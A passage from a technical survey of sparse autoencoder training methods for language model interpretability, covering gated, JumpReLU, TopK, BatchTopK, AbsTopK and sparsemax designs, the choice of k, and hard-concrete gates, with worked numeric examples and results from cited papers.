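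Another experiment on the one-layer model tested whether shrinkage explained the whole gap between L1 SAEs and gated SAEs. The researchers froze the encoder and decoder directions of trained L1 SAEs and learned a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap. The L1 penalty evidently leads to worse directions as well as smaller activations, and rescaling a trained SAE cannot fix the directions.

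The gated latents were about as easy to interpret as the other latents. Raters judged 342 latents as uninterpretable (0), perhaps interpretable (1) or interpretable (2), without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

### JumpReLU and the L0 penalty

Because its two pre-activations share a direction, a gated SAE is mathematically equivalent to a simpler network with one pre-activation $\pi_j$ and one threshold $\theta_j$ per latent. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained this simpler network directly. Its activation function, JumpReLU, is

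$$\text{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(\pi) = \begin{cases} \pi & \text{if } \pi > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The loss penalises L0 itself:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j \mathbf{1}\big[\pi_j > \theta_j\big]$$

In the running example, an activation of 3 now has no error and a fixed penalty of 1, for a total loss of 1. Switching the latent off gives a loss of 9. An activation of 2.5 gives a loss of 1.25, because the penalty is the same as for 3 and the error is larger. The best choice is therefore always the full target or zero, and the latent should stay on if $t^2 > \lambda$. The table compares the two penalties at $\lambda = 1$.

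| Target | Best activation under L1 | Loss | Best activation under L0 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3 | 1 |

The L1 penalty keeps the latent with target 0.8 active but shrinks it to less than half that value, whereas the L0 penalty removes it and leaves the strong latent unchanged. Lengthening the decoder columns does not lower the L0 penalty, because the number of active latents stays the same.

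### Training the thresholds

On any single input, the L0 penalty gives the threshold no usable gradient. But SAE training minimises the average loss over many inputs, and some of those will have pre-activations close to the threshold. Raising it slightly switches the latent off on those inputs, which increases their error and saves them the penalty. The gradient of the average loss is therefore

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_j} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_j \mid \pi_j = \theta_j\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_j(\theta_j), \qquad I_j = 2\theta_j\, w_j \cdot (h - \hat h)$$

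Here $p_j(\theta_j)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. $I_j$ is the increase in squared error from switching the latent off, if $\hat h$ includes half of the latent's own contribution at the threshold. In the one-latent example $I_j = \theta^2$, so with $\lambda = 1$ the gradient is $(\theta^2 - 1)\,p(\theta)$. Gradient descent therefore moves the threshold toward 1, which agrees with the rule of keeping a latent when $t^2 > 1$.

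A batch of data almost never contains a pre-activation exactly at the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use the inputs that fall in a window around it, whose width $\varepsilon$ is the bandwidth. In the backward pass they substitute

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(\pi) := -\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon}K\!\left(\frac{\pi-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\mathbf{1}[\pi>\theta] := -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}K\!\left(\frac{\pi-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

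The function $K$, called the kernel, is 1 inside the window (when its argument is between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$) and 0 outside it. Over a batch of $N$ inputs, the chain rule then gives

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(I_j(h_i) - \lambda\big)\,K\!\left(\frac{\pi_j(h_i)-\theta_j}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

This straight-through estimator is better founded than the simple version because it is a standard statistical estimate of the true gradient of the average loss.

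If the bandwidth is too small, the gradient estimate is noisy because few inputs fall in the window. Suppose a batch has 4,096 inputs and the density at the threshold is 2. A window of width 0.001 contains about 8 inputs on average. A window of width 0.0001 contains fewer than one on average, so over 40% of batches would give no gradient and the rest would give a very large one.

Too large a bandwidth biases the estimate because it includes inputs far from the threshold, where $I_j$ has a different value. In the one-latent example with evenly spread pre-activations, the threshold would settle at about 1.01 instead of 1 with a window of width 0.1. With a window of width 1, it would settle at 1.13, and latents with targets between 1 and 1.13 would wrongly stay off.

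Rajamanoharan and colleagues scaled activations to a mean squared length of 1 and found that a bandwidth of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ worked well across models and layers. Other kernel shapes gave similar results. A single bandwidth is still a compromise because it can be too wide for some latents. Rajamanoharan said in an online discussion of the paper that tailoring the bandwidth would require a reliable way to adapt it during training.

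In this original method, only the thresholds receive a gradient from the sparsity penalty. The encoder and decoder learn purely from the reconstruction error. The same estimator also works with other penalties built on L0, including one that aims for a chosen value:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{L_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2$$

SAEs trained with this penalty ended close to their targets and reconstructed about as well as the others, so there was no need to search for the right $\lambda$.

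### The Gemma 2 9B comparison

*Jumping Ahead* tested the method on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model from 2024. The researchers trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on 8 billion tokens, at the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of three layers. They compared JumpReLU SAEs with gated SAEs trained with either form of the L1 penalty, and with TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active on each input. They left out ordinary L1 SAEs, which gated SAEs had already outperformed.

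At a given L0, patching in a JumpReLU SAE raised the model's loss less than patching in a gated SAE, and JumpReLU matched TopK or did slightly better. But JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did, and these latents tended to be harder to interpret. They always made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or at most 78 latents, but each adds at least 0.1 to the mean L0. Anthropic found that very frequent latents were a common result of methods that reduce shrinkage, and considered them a problem mainly when L0 was high.

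Five raters judged the interpretability of 405 latents from 81 SAEs, without knowing the type of SAE. They answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each latent mostly had a single meaning, and the three types of SAE received similar answers. With only five latents per SAE, the test could have missed a modest difference.

The automated test was larger, covering 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. Gemini Flash, a Google language model, wrote an explanation of each latent from examples of text that activated it, then used the explanation to predict the activations. The mean correlation between predicted and real activations was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for gated SAEs, but scores varied far more within each type than between types. The model predicted activations on the same texts it had used to write the explanations, so a good score does not show that an explanation holds for new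 text.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that JumpReLU was a mild improvement. That seems fair for one model family, although they report similar preliminary results on the Pythia models.

### Later training recipes and use in 2026

The original method was awkward to train. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* (2025), a practitioner's account, reports that L0 barely responded to the penalty weight for the first billion tokens and that training took about 2 billion. This is probably because the penalty acts only on the thresholds, and only through the few inputs near each one.

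The method praised in that title comes from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). It makes three main changes. First, the straight-through gradient reaches all the parameters, so the encoder and decoder also respond to the penalty. Second, a smoother function replaces the count:

$$\lambda \sum_j \tanh\big(4\, z_j\, \|w_j\|\big)$$

This function rises steeply near zero and then levels off. For the latent with activation 3 and a unit decoder column, $\tanh(12)$ is almost exactly 1 and its slope is close to zero, so the penalty barely shrinks the activation. For an activation of 0.1, the value is 0.38, and the slope still pushes the latent towards zero. Third, a small extra penalty on latents that do not fire helps keep them from dying.

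Anthropic uses a bandwidth of 2, but it scales activation vectors to an average length of $\sqrt{d}$ instead of about 1. For vectors with 4,096 entries, this bandwidth corresponds to about 0.03 on the original paper's scale, some 30 times the original bandwidth. According to the practitioner's account, L0 responded to the penalty weight under Anthropic's recipe much as it does in L1 training, and the recipe also worked on toy models where the original had failed. Anthropic published no benchmarks or ablations with the recipe, so it isn't clear which of the changes matters most.

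JumpReLU was still widely used in 2026, though not universally. Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, the documentation for a popular training library, calls it state of the art but harder to train than BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents across a batch. Among public collections of SAEs, Google's Gemma Scope 2, for the Gemma 3 models, uses JumpReLU, while Qwen-Scope, for Alibaba's Qwen models, uses TopK.

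In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a second collection of SAEs for the Qwen models, using JumpReLU. The SAEs have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and cover the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They kept the original bandwidth of 0.001 and set a target L0 of 80 or 160. Raising the target from 80 to 160 barely changed the explained variance but generally reduced the damage to the model's predictions. In the 4-billion-parameter model, SAEs on the MLP outputs of middle layers explained notably less variance than those on attention outputs, but MLP SAEs generally preserved the model's predictions better.

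He and colleagues also made the models refuse requests by adding one latent's decoder direction to the residual stream. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests, this raised the 4-billion-parameter model's refusals of unsafe requests from 68.5% to 95%. But it also raised refusals of safe requests from 3.2% to 51.6%, so the latent seems to promote refusal in general more than it detects harm. Adding a random latent's direction cut refusals of unsafe requests to 2.3%, which suggests that the intervention disrupts the model even when the latent is unrelated to refusal. Despite the paper's title, He and colleagues did not systematically test whether the latents are interpretable, and they did not compare JumpReLU with other methods.

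### Sign-aware gates

In all the SAEs described so far, latents are either positive or zero. If a model represents "pressure too high" and "pressure too low" as opposite directions, such an SAE needs two latents to represent one axis. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) introduces an SAE in which a single latent can take either sign. Each latent's gate has two thresholds, $\delta^+$ and $\delta^-$. The latent is positive if the gate's pre-activation is above $\delta^+$, negative if it is below $-\delta^-$, and zero in between. As in a gated SAE, the L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it doesn't shrink the latent's positive or negative values.

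If a fraction $p$ of the features come in opposite pairs, a sign-aware SAE needs only $H(1 - p/2)$ latents to replace a dictionary of $H$, a reduction of at most half. Wieciech and colleagues tested that maximum reduction by comparing sign-aware SAEs with 16,384 latents to gated SAEs with 32,768, at three sites in each of two models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. At an L0 of 64, the difference in explained variance ranged from 0.008 in favour of the gated SAE to 0.022 in favour of the sign-aware one. The share of dead latents was 35 to 82 percentage points lower in the sign-aware SAEs at all six sites.

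Although the sign-aware SAE was half the size of the gated SAE, it had more live latents when both recovered 75% of the loss at Pythia's MLP output. It had about 16,300 alive, while the gated SAE had about 8,800 because 73% of its latents were dead. The sign-aware SAE's advantage there may come as much from keeping latents alive as from giving them two signs. Compared with gated SAEs that also had 16,384 latents, the sign-aware version explained more variance at both MLP sites, by 0.017 and 0.013, and about the same or slightly less at the other four.

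In these experiments, removing the extra reconstruction term from gated training killed 98% of the latents, reduced L0 to about 2, and left the SAE recovering only 27% of the loss. Learned thresholds can also make training unstable. At full width on SmolLM3-3B's residual stream, some sign-aware SAEs collapsed when their thresholds began to train, and their final reconstructions were far worse than always predicting the average activation. Starting with small thresholds and resetting those of dead latents prevented the collapse.

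The positive and negative sides of a signed latent need not have opposite meanings. In a blinded audit, Wieciech and colleagues found that the two sides rarely formed an opposition that a judge could name. One latent fired in one direction on text about "Parent Revolution" and in the other on text about media owned by Rupert Murdoch. Intervening on a single signed latent did push the model's output in opposite directions, while intervening on pairs of opposite latents in ordinary SAEs did not. But researchers may still have to interpret each side separately, so halving the number of latents may not halve that work.

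## Top-k selection

On every input, a TopK SAE keeps the $k$ latents with the largest pre-activations and sets the others to zero. This fixes L0 in advance, so there is no penalty weight to tune. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey introduced the design in 2013 as the k-sparse autoencoder, and Gao and colleagues later applied it to GPT-2 and GPT-4.

### The forward and backward pass

For an activation vector $h$, the SAE computes

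$$\pi = W_{\text{in}}(h - b), \qquad z = \text{TopK}_k(\pi), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}}z + b$$

Suppose there are four latents and $k = 2$. On token A their pre-activations are 5, 4, 3 and 0.5, so TopK keeps the 5 and the 4 and outputs $(5, 4, 0, 0)$. On token B they are 2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, so the output is $(2, 0.4, 0, 0)$. Every token uses exactly two latents, so L0 is 2 by construction. Gao and colleagues also applied a ReLU in case one of the top $k$ was negative, but this made no visible difference to training because the top $k$ out of many thousands are almost always positive.

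The loss is just the reconstruction error, $\|h - \hat h\|^2$. In the backward pass, only the surviving latents receive a gradient:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_j} = \begin{cases} -2\, w_j \cdot (h - \hat h) & \text{if } j \text{ is in the top } k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

TopK leaves the selected values unchanged, so gradients can pass through them without a straight-through estimator. However, these gradients don't include the effect of a change in the ranking. On token A, adding the third latent might remove much of the remaining error, but the gradient doesn't push its value from 3 to above 4. The latent can enter the top two only if training on other inputs happens to raise its value or lower those of the latents ranked above it.

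TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, so they also avoid shrinkage. Gao and colleagues checked this by freezing the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searching for the activations that minimised the error. These tended to be larger than the encoder's activations in L1 SAEs, as expected from shrinkage, but were equally likely to be larger or smaller in TopK SAEs. The search improved reconstruction in both types, so a TopK encoder still makes some activations too large or too small. The search closed only part of the gap between the two types, which fits the earlier finding that an L1 penalty also leads to worse directions.

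### Dead latents and the auxiliary loss

A latent that never reaches the top $k$ gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so that loss can't revive it. Larger dictionaries make this more likely because more latents share the same $k$ places. With 2 million latents and $k = 32$, the average latent can fire only about once in 65,000 tokens. When Gao and colleagues trained an SAE of this size on GPT-2 without countermeasures, up to 90% of its latents died. Dead latents waste computing time and make reconstruction worse. L1 SAEs also have dead latents. In one that Anthropic trained with 34 million latents, only 12 million were alive.

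Gao and colleagues revive dead latents with an auxiliary loss called AuxK. On each input, it takes the error left by the main reconstruction, $e = h - \hat h$, and reconstructs this error using only the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them. If $\hat e$ is the result, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|e - \hat e\|^2$$

The second term gives dead latents a gradient toward representing what the live latents fail to represent. As they get better at this, they start to enter the main top $k$. Training takes only about 10% longer because the dead latents' pre-activations are already available from the main encoder pass.

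The other countermeasure is to initialize each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, so that the latent at first responds to the same direction it writes. Combining this with AuxK produced most of the reduction in dead latents and kept their share to 7% in the 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4.

### The original scaling results

Because TopK fixes L0, Gao and colleagues could vary the number of latents $n$ and the number active $k$ separately. For SAEs trained on GPT-4 until they stopped improving, they fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

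$$\text{FVU}(n, k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

With $k = 32$, increasing the number of latents from 16,384 to 131,072 lowers the FVU from 0.51 to 0.42. Also raising $k$ to 128 lowers it to 0.34. The second term does not depend on $n$, so at $k = 32$ the formula never falls below 0.20 for any dictionary size. This floor cannot hold indefinitely, because a large enough dictionary could list the data. Gao and colleagues suspect that the floor reflects activations with little structure, which are very hard to compress. When they trained SAEs on random noise, the error fell far more slowly with dictionary size than on GPT-2.

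The number of training tokens needed grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$ with dictionary size $n$, so doubling the dictionary required about 57% more tokens. Larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error. These results are now mainly of historical interest because they concern GPT-2 and the GPT-4 family, and the formula describes only reconstruction. Gao and colleagues note that comparing errors across dictionary sizes is not quite fair, because a larger dictionary can reconstruct more easily whether or not its latents are meaningful.

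### BatchTopK

Gao and colleagues thought that forcing every token to use exactly $k$ latents was probably a mistake, and that fixing only the average would be better. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) do this in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* by ranking the pre-activations of a whole batch together. For a batch of $B$ tokens, BatchTopK keeps the $Bk$ largest values, whichever tokens they belong to.

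For tokens A and B with $k = 2$, there are four places to fill. The four largest values are 5, 4 and 3 from token A and 2 from token B, so BatchTopK keeps three latents on A and one on B. If the decoder columns are perpendicular and have length 1, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the values set to zero:

| | Token A keeps | Token B keeps | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 5, 4 | 2, 0.4 | 9.25 + 0.10 = 9.35 |
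| BatchTopK | 5, 4, 3 | 2 | 0.25 + 0.26 = 0.51 |

Both use four latents, but TopK spends one of them on the 0.4 and has to drop the 3.

BatchTopK makes each token's latents depend on the other tokens in its batch. If token A shared a batch with a token whose pre-activations were 9, 8, 7 and 6, that token would take all four places and A would have none. This would be awkward when interpreting a single text, so after training Bussmann and colleagues replace the ranking with a fixed threshold, equal to the average over many batches of the smallest value that survived:

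$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{batches}}\big[\min\{z_{ij} : z_{ij} > 0\}\big]$$

In the batch containing A and B, the smallest activation kept is 2. If the smallest kept in a second batch were 1.6, the threshold would be their average, 1.8, and A would keep three latents and B one, regardless of what else was in the batch. The trained SAE is then a JumpReLU SAE whose latents all share one threshold, and its mean L0 on new text is close to, but not exactly, $k$.

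Bussmann and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B at $k = 16$, 32 and 64. BatchTopK generally reconstructed activations better than TopK and degraded the model's predictions less. It activated a single latent on some tokens and over 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were the marker that opens each text, which carries little information.

In GPT-2, BatchTopK reconstructed better than JumpReLU and better preserved the model's predictions. In Gemma, it reconstructed better at every $k$ but preserved the predictions better only at $k = 16$. JumpReLU may have been at a disadvantage, since all the SAEs trained on a billion tokens, about half of what the original JumpReLU method seems to need. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether BatchTopK latents are easier or harder to interpret.

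### Activation functions as penalties

ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK look like separate inventions, but Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive all three from one formula. Given a penalty $r$, its proximal operator takes a vector $u$ and returns the best compromise between staying close to $u$ and keeping the penalty low:

$$\text{prox}_r(u) = \arg\min_v\; \tfrac12\|v - u\|^2 + r(v)$$

Different penalties give different activation functions. Each penalty below also rules out negative values. The examples use the pre-activations of tokens A and B, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $k = 2$.

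| Penalty | Proximal operator | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations | ReLU shifted down by $\lambda$ | 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| $\lambda$ times the number active | JumpReLU with threshold $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| Infinite if more than $k$ are active, otherwise zero | TopK | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 2, 0.4, 0, 0 |

In the first row, shrinkage makes every surviving value 0.5 too small. The thresholds differ from those in the previous section only because of the factor of $\tfrac12$ in front of the squared error.

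A classical algorithm for finding sparse codes alternates between taking a small step that reduces the reconstruction error and applying the proximal operator. Starting from a code of all zeros, the first round gives $\text{prox}(D^{\top}(h - b))$, where $D$ is the dictionary. Replacing $D^{\top}$ with a trainable matrix gives an SAE encoder. The encoder therefore performs one round of an algorithm that normally takes many, so it can miss the best code, as it did in the colour example.

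BatchTopK works like an L0 penalty whose weight adjusts until the average number of active latents per token is $k$. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes top-k selection as minimising the error under a constraint on the number of active latents, which is equivalent to adding a penalty for each active latent. TopK sets a separate penalty for each token, whereas BatchTopK sets one for the whole batch. With perpendicular directions, a latent at value $t$ removes $t^2$ from the squared error, so it stays active only if $t^2$ exceeds the penalty. To leave exactly two latents active on each token, TopK needs a penalty between 9 and 16 on token A and between 0.09 and 0.16 on token B. To leave an average of two active, BatchTopK can use any single penalty between 0.25 and 4.

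Zhu and colleagues then remove the rule against negative values. Their AbsTopK keeps the $k$ values farthest from zero, with their signs unchanged. With pre-activations of 3, −4, 1 and −0.5 and $k = 2$, TopK keeps the 3 and the 1, but AbsTopK keeps the −4 and the 3. One latent can then represent a concept and its opposite, as in a sign-aware SAE. In one of their examples, a latent is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

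Zhu and colleagues report that, in four language models, AbsTopK outperformed TopK and JumpReLU at reconstructing activations and across seven probing and steering tasks. It also matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on examples without a concept from the average on examples with it. Signed latents double the number of directions available, which may explain part of the improvement in reconstruction. The man/woman latent may be unusually tidy, judging by the audit of sign-aware SAEs.

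### What a wrong k does

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that $k$ has a correct value, because an SAE allowed too few active latents learns the wrong directions. They showed this on synthetic data, where the true features are known. Most papers instead treat $k$ as a free choice that trades sparsity for accuracy.

In the smallest experiment, five perpendicular features each occurred on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. Four of them tended to occur together with the fifth. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features correctly. When a second SAE started from this solution but trained with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each took on some of the fifth feature's direction. When the four features instead tended not to occur with the fifth, their latents took on a negative amount of it. In a language model, this could give a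 latent for French poetry a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter because the two topics rarely appear together.

Mixing features in one latent can reduce the error when an input contains more features than the number of latents allowed to be active. Suppose feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs, features 1 and 2 occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. Each has strength 1, and only one latent may be active. If the latents match the true features exactly, the SAE reconstructs feature 1 perfectly when it is alone but misses feature 2 whenever both occur, so the average squared error is 0.4. If the first latent instead points along a mixture of 0.6 of feature 1 and 0.4 of feature 2, the error on feature 1 alone rises from 0 to 0.31, but the error on both together falls from 1 to 0.08, which lowers the average to 0.15.

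The error falls to zero if one of the two latents represents feature 1 and the other represents features 1 and 2 together, although neither latent represents feature 2 by itself.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general version for a simplified SAE that has no biases and uses the same directions for reading and writing. If some inputs have more than $k$ active features, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so gradient descent moves away from it. Taken literally, this would affect a TopK SAE even when $k$ equals the true average number of active features, because some inputs have more than the average. The problem may be smaller than the proof implies for SAEs with biases, since features that occurred independently did not mix in the experiments.

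A larger experiment used 50 features with a true L0 of 11. The SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features and limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. The correct dictionary would therefore have looked worse than the wrong one on a plot of reconstruction against sparsity. This weakens much of the evidence for TopK and BatchTopK, because that evidence consists largely of such comparisons, often with $k$ between 16 and 128.

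Setting $k$ too high also causes problems. At an L0 of 18, the SAE in the same experiment mixed some features but still learned many correctly, whereas at an L0 of 5 the mixing affected every latent. Gao and colleagues saw a related problem in GPT-2, whose activations have 768 dimensions. At $k = 512$, many latents fired on a large share of tokens and were noticeably less interpretable. When so many latents are active at once, an SAE can reconstruct activations well by learning the directions of greatest variance, without finding any sparse features.

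An L0 that starts too high is easier to correct during training than one that starts too low. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually lowered L0 from 20 to 11, the SAE still learned the right features. When they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

### Looking for the right k

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect sign. If many latents have absorbed some of the same feature, their decoder directions become more alike. For example, if two otherwise perpendicular latents of length 1 each contain 0.3 of a third feature, the cosine of the angle between them rises from 0 to 0.09. Their measure is the average size of this cosine over all pairs of the $n$ latents:

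$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(w_i, w_j)\big|$$

On the synthetic data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. For BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at a range of L0 values, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply in both models once L0 dropped below about 200. Performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a few latents can classify text, peaked at an L0 of around 200.

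The measure is more useful for ruling out L0 values that are too low than for finding the best one. In one layer of Gemma, the curve was almost flat over a wide range of L0 above 200, and it followed the probing scores less closely at high L0. Using the measure also requires training many SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimise $c_{\text{dec}}$, which worked well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

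A single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK at L0s this high, probably because each latent has its own threshold. On the synthetic data, JumpReLU SAEs trained with Anthropic's recipe also settled near the true L0 over a wide range of penalty weights.

If the estimate of about 200 is right, most public SAEs are too sparse, because the majority of those that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed had an L0 below 100. The more recent *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) builds on BatchTopK to let latents carry information from one token to the next. It uses $k = 20$ on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the best value is 200 to 250. Its dictionaries have half as many latents, which should lower the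 best value, but probably not by a factor of ten, since halving the dictionary in the synthetic experiment lowered it only from 11 to 7.6.

The estimate is based on two indirect signals in a few layers of two small models. Using it would also mean that a person explaining a single token has to consider 200 latents instead of 20.

### Penalties before the top-k step

TopK does not constrain the values it discards. These values have no effect on the output or the loss, so a latent can respond moderately to many unrelated inputs without any pressure to become more selective. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) add a penalty on the activations before selection and test two versions of the penalty.

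The first version is an L1 penalty on only the activations that TopK discards. For token A with $k = 2$, this is $3 + 0.5 = 3.5$. The surviving 5 and 4 incur no penalty, so they do not shrink. The second version penalises the ratio of the sum of all the activations to the length of the activation vector:

$$\frac{\sum_j a_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}}$$

Scaling all the activations up or down leaves this ratio unchanged, so shrinking them all equally cannot lower it. Its square is roughly the number of latents that matter, about 3.1 for token A and 1.8 for token B. Both penalties skip latents that never reach the top $k$ in the batch. Otherwise the penalties would push these latents further down with no reconstruction gradient to oppose them, and more would die.

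Jacquier and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on three image models. They scored each latent's monosemanticity by how similar the images that activate it most are to one another, and its class purity by the share of its activating images that belong to their most common class. The table gives the average of each score for ImageNet photos at $k = 32$.

| Image model | Plain TopK | With L1 on discarded values | With ratio penalty |
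|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.498, 22.0% | 0.526, 27.8% | 0.503, 23.2% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.586, 28.5% | 0.594, 31.0% | 0.586, 28.6% |
| Supervised ViT | 0.346, 24.4% | 0.474, 38.4% | 0.414, 31.0% |

Across both image collections and $k = 32$, 64 and 128, the L1 version raised monosemanticity by 0.008 to 0.128 and changed explained variance by at most 0.005. The ratio version raised monosemanticity less but improved explained variance every time, by up to 0.024. Using a different $k$ after training normally hurts a TopK SAE's reconstruction, and the ratio version also made the SAEs less sensitive to this change. The L1 version tended to reduce the number of dead latents, while the ratio version tended to increase it, in one case from 140 to 254.

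The gains were large only for the supervised ViT. Jacquier and colleagues chose the penalty weights that most improved monosemanticity on validation data, and they did not test language models. The L1 version could also reinforce a poor choice of $k$, since it pushes down token A's value of 3, which BatchTopK would have kept.

### Encoders that choose the number of latents

In other designs, the encoder sets the number of active latents for each input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe a 2025 attempt, the Approximate Feature Activation SAE, which adds latents until their combined length is close to the input's. It assumes that features are nearly perpendicular, and it tends to activate far more latents than researchers usually consider practical.

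Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, replace TopK with sparsemax, a function that subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

$$z_j = \max(s_j - \tau,\, 0), \qquad \tau \text{ chosen so that } \sum_j z_j = 1$$

The scores $s_j$ measure how well the input matches each dictionary vector. Sparsemax outputs must sum to 1, so the number of active latents depends on how close the leading scores are to each other. If the scores are one tenth of the pre-activations in the running example, token A has scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.05, which give a threshold of 0.067 and three active latents. Token B's scores of 0.2, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01 sum to less than 1, so its threshold is negative and all four latents are active. BatchTopK keeps only one latent for token B, because only one value is large, while sparsemax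 keeps all four because no score is far enough ahead of the rest. Sparsemax activations are also shares of a fixed total, so they do not directly measure how strongly a feature is present.

In GPT-2, with a dictionary of 3,072 vectors, Wang and colleagues report a normalised squared error of 0.005 for the new SAE, compared with 0.014 for both TopK and BatchTopK. With 24,576 vectors, the errors were 0.039 for the new SAE, 0.055 for TopK and 0.060 for BatchTopK. The comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing the number of latents, because the new SAE's encoder and decoder also share the same dictionary vectors. The error tables do not give L0 either, so the new SAE may have used more latents. Some of the baselines also gave odd results. For example, TopK's error rose from 0.010 to 0.055 when the dictionary doubled from 12,288 to 24,576 vectors.

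## Random gates and randomly shortened dictionaries

Another way to train an on/off choice is to open each gate at random, with a trainable probability. Researchers use such gates mainly to find which existing parts of a model are needed for a task. The original Matryoshka SAEs instead randomise the length of the dictionary. This keeps general latents active where an ordinary SAE would activate a more specific latent in their place.

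### The hard-concrete gate

The simplest random gate is 1 with probability $\pi$ and 0 otherwise. The expected number of open gates is easy to penalise. The reconstruction error is harder to train on, because it depends on the 0 or 1 actually drawn, and a slight rise in $\pi$ usually leaves that draw unchanged. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, got around this with a gate that varies continuously but still takes the exact values 0 and 1 much of the time. They built it for pruning networks during training. Each draw has four steps:

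$$u \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1), \qquad s = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right)$$

$$\bar s = s\,(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma, \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0, \bar s))$$

The sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The trainable parameter is $\log\alpha$, and raising it makes the gate more likely to open. A lower temperature $\beta$ pushes $s$ towards the ends of its range. The third step stretches that range so that it runs from $\gamma$, slightly below 0, to $\zeta$, slightly above 1. The last step sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

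The usual settings are $\beta = \tfrac23$, $\gamma = -0.1$ and $\zeta = 1.1$. With $\log\alpha = 0$, a draw of $u = 0.3$ gives $s = 0.22$, which stretches to a gate value of 0.16. A draw of $u = 0.1$ gives $s = 0.036$, which stretches to $-0.057$, and clipping sets this to 0, so the gate is closed.

The penalty is the probability that the gate is not zero, which has a simple formula:

$$P(z \neq 0) = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\log\alpha - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right) = \text{sigmoid}(\log\alpha + 1.60)$$

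The 1.60 is $\tfrac23\log 11$. The table shows how the draws divide.

| $\log\alpha$ | Exactly 0 | Between 0 and 1 | Exactly 1 | $P(z \neq 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 19% | 80% | 0.99 |
| 0 | 17% | 66% | 17% | 0.83 |
| −3 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.20 |

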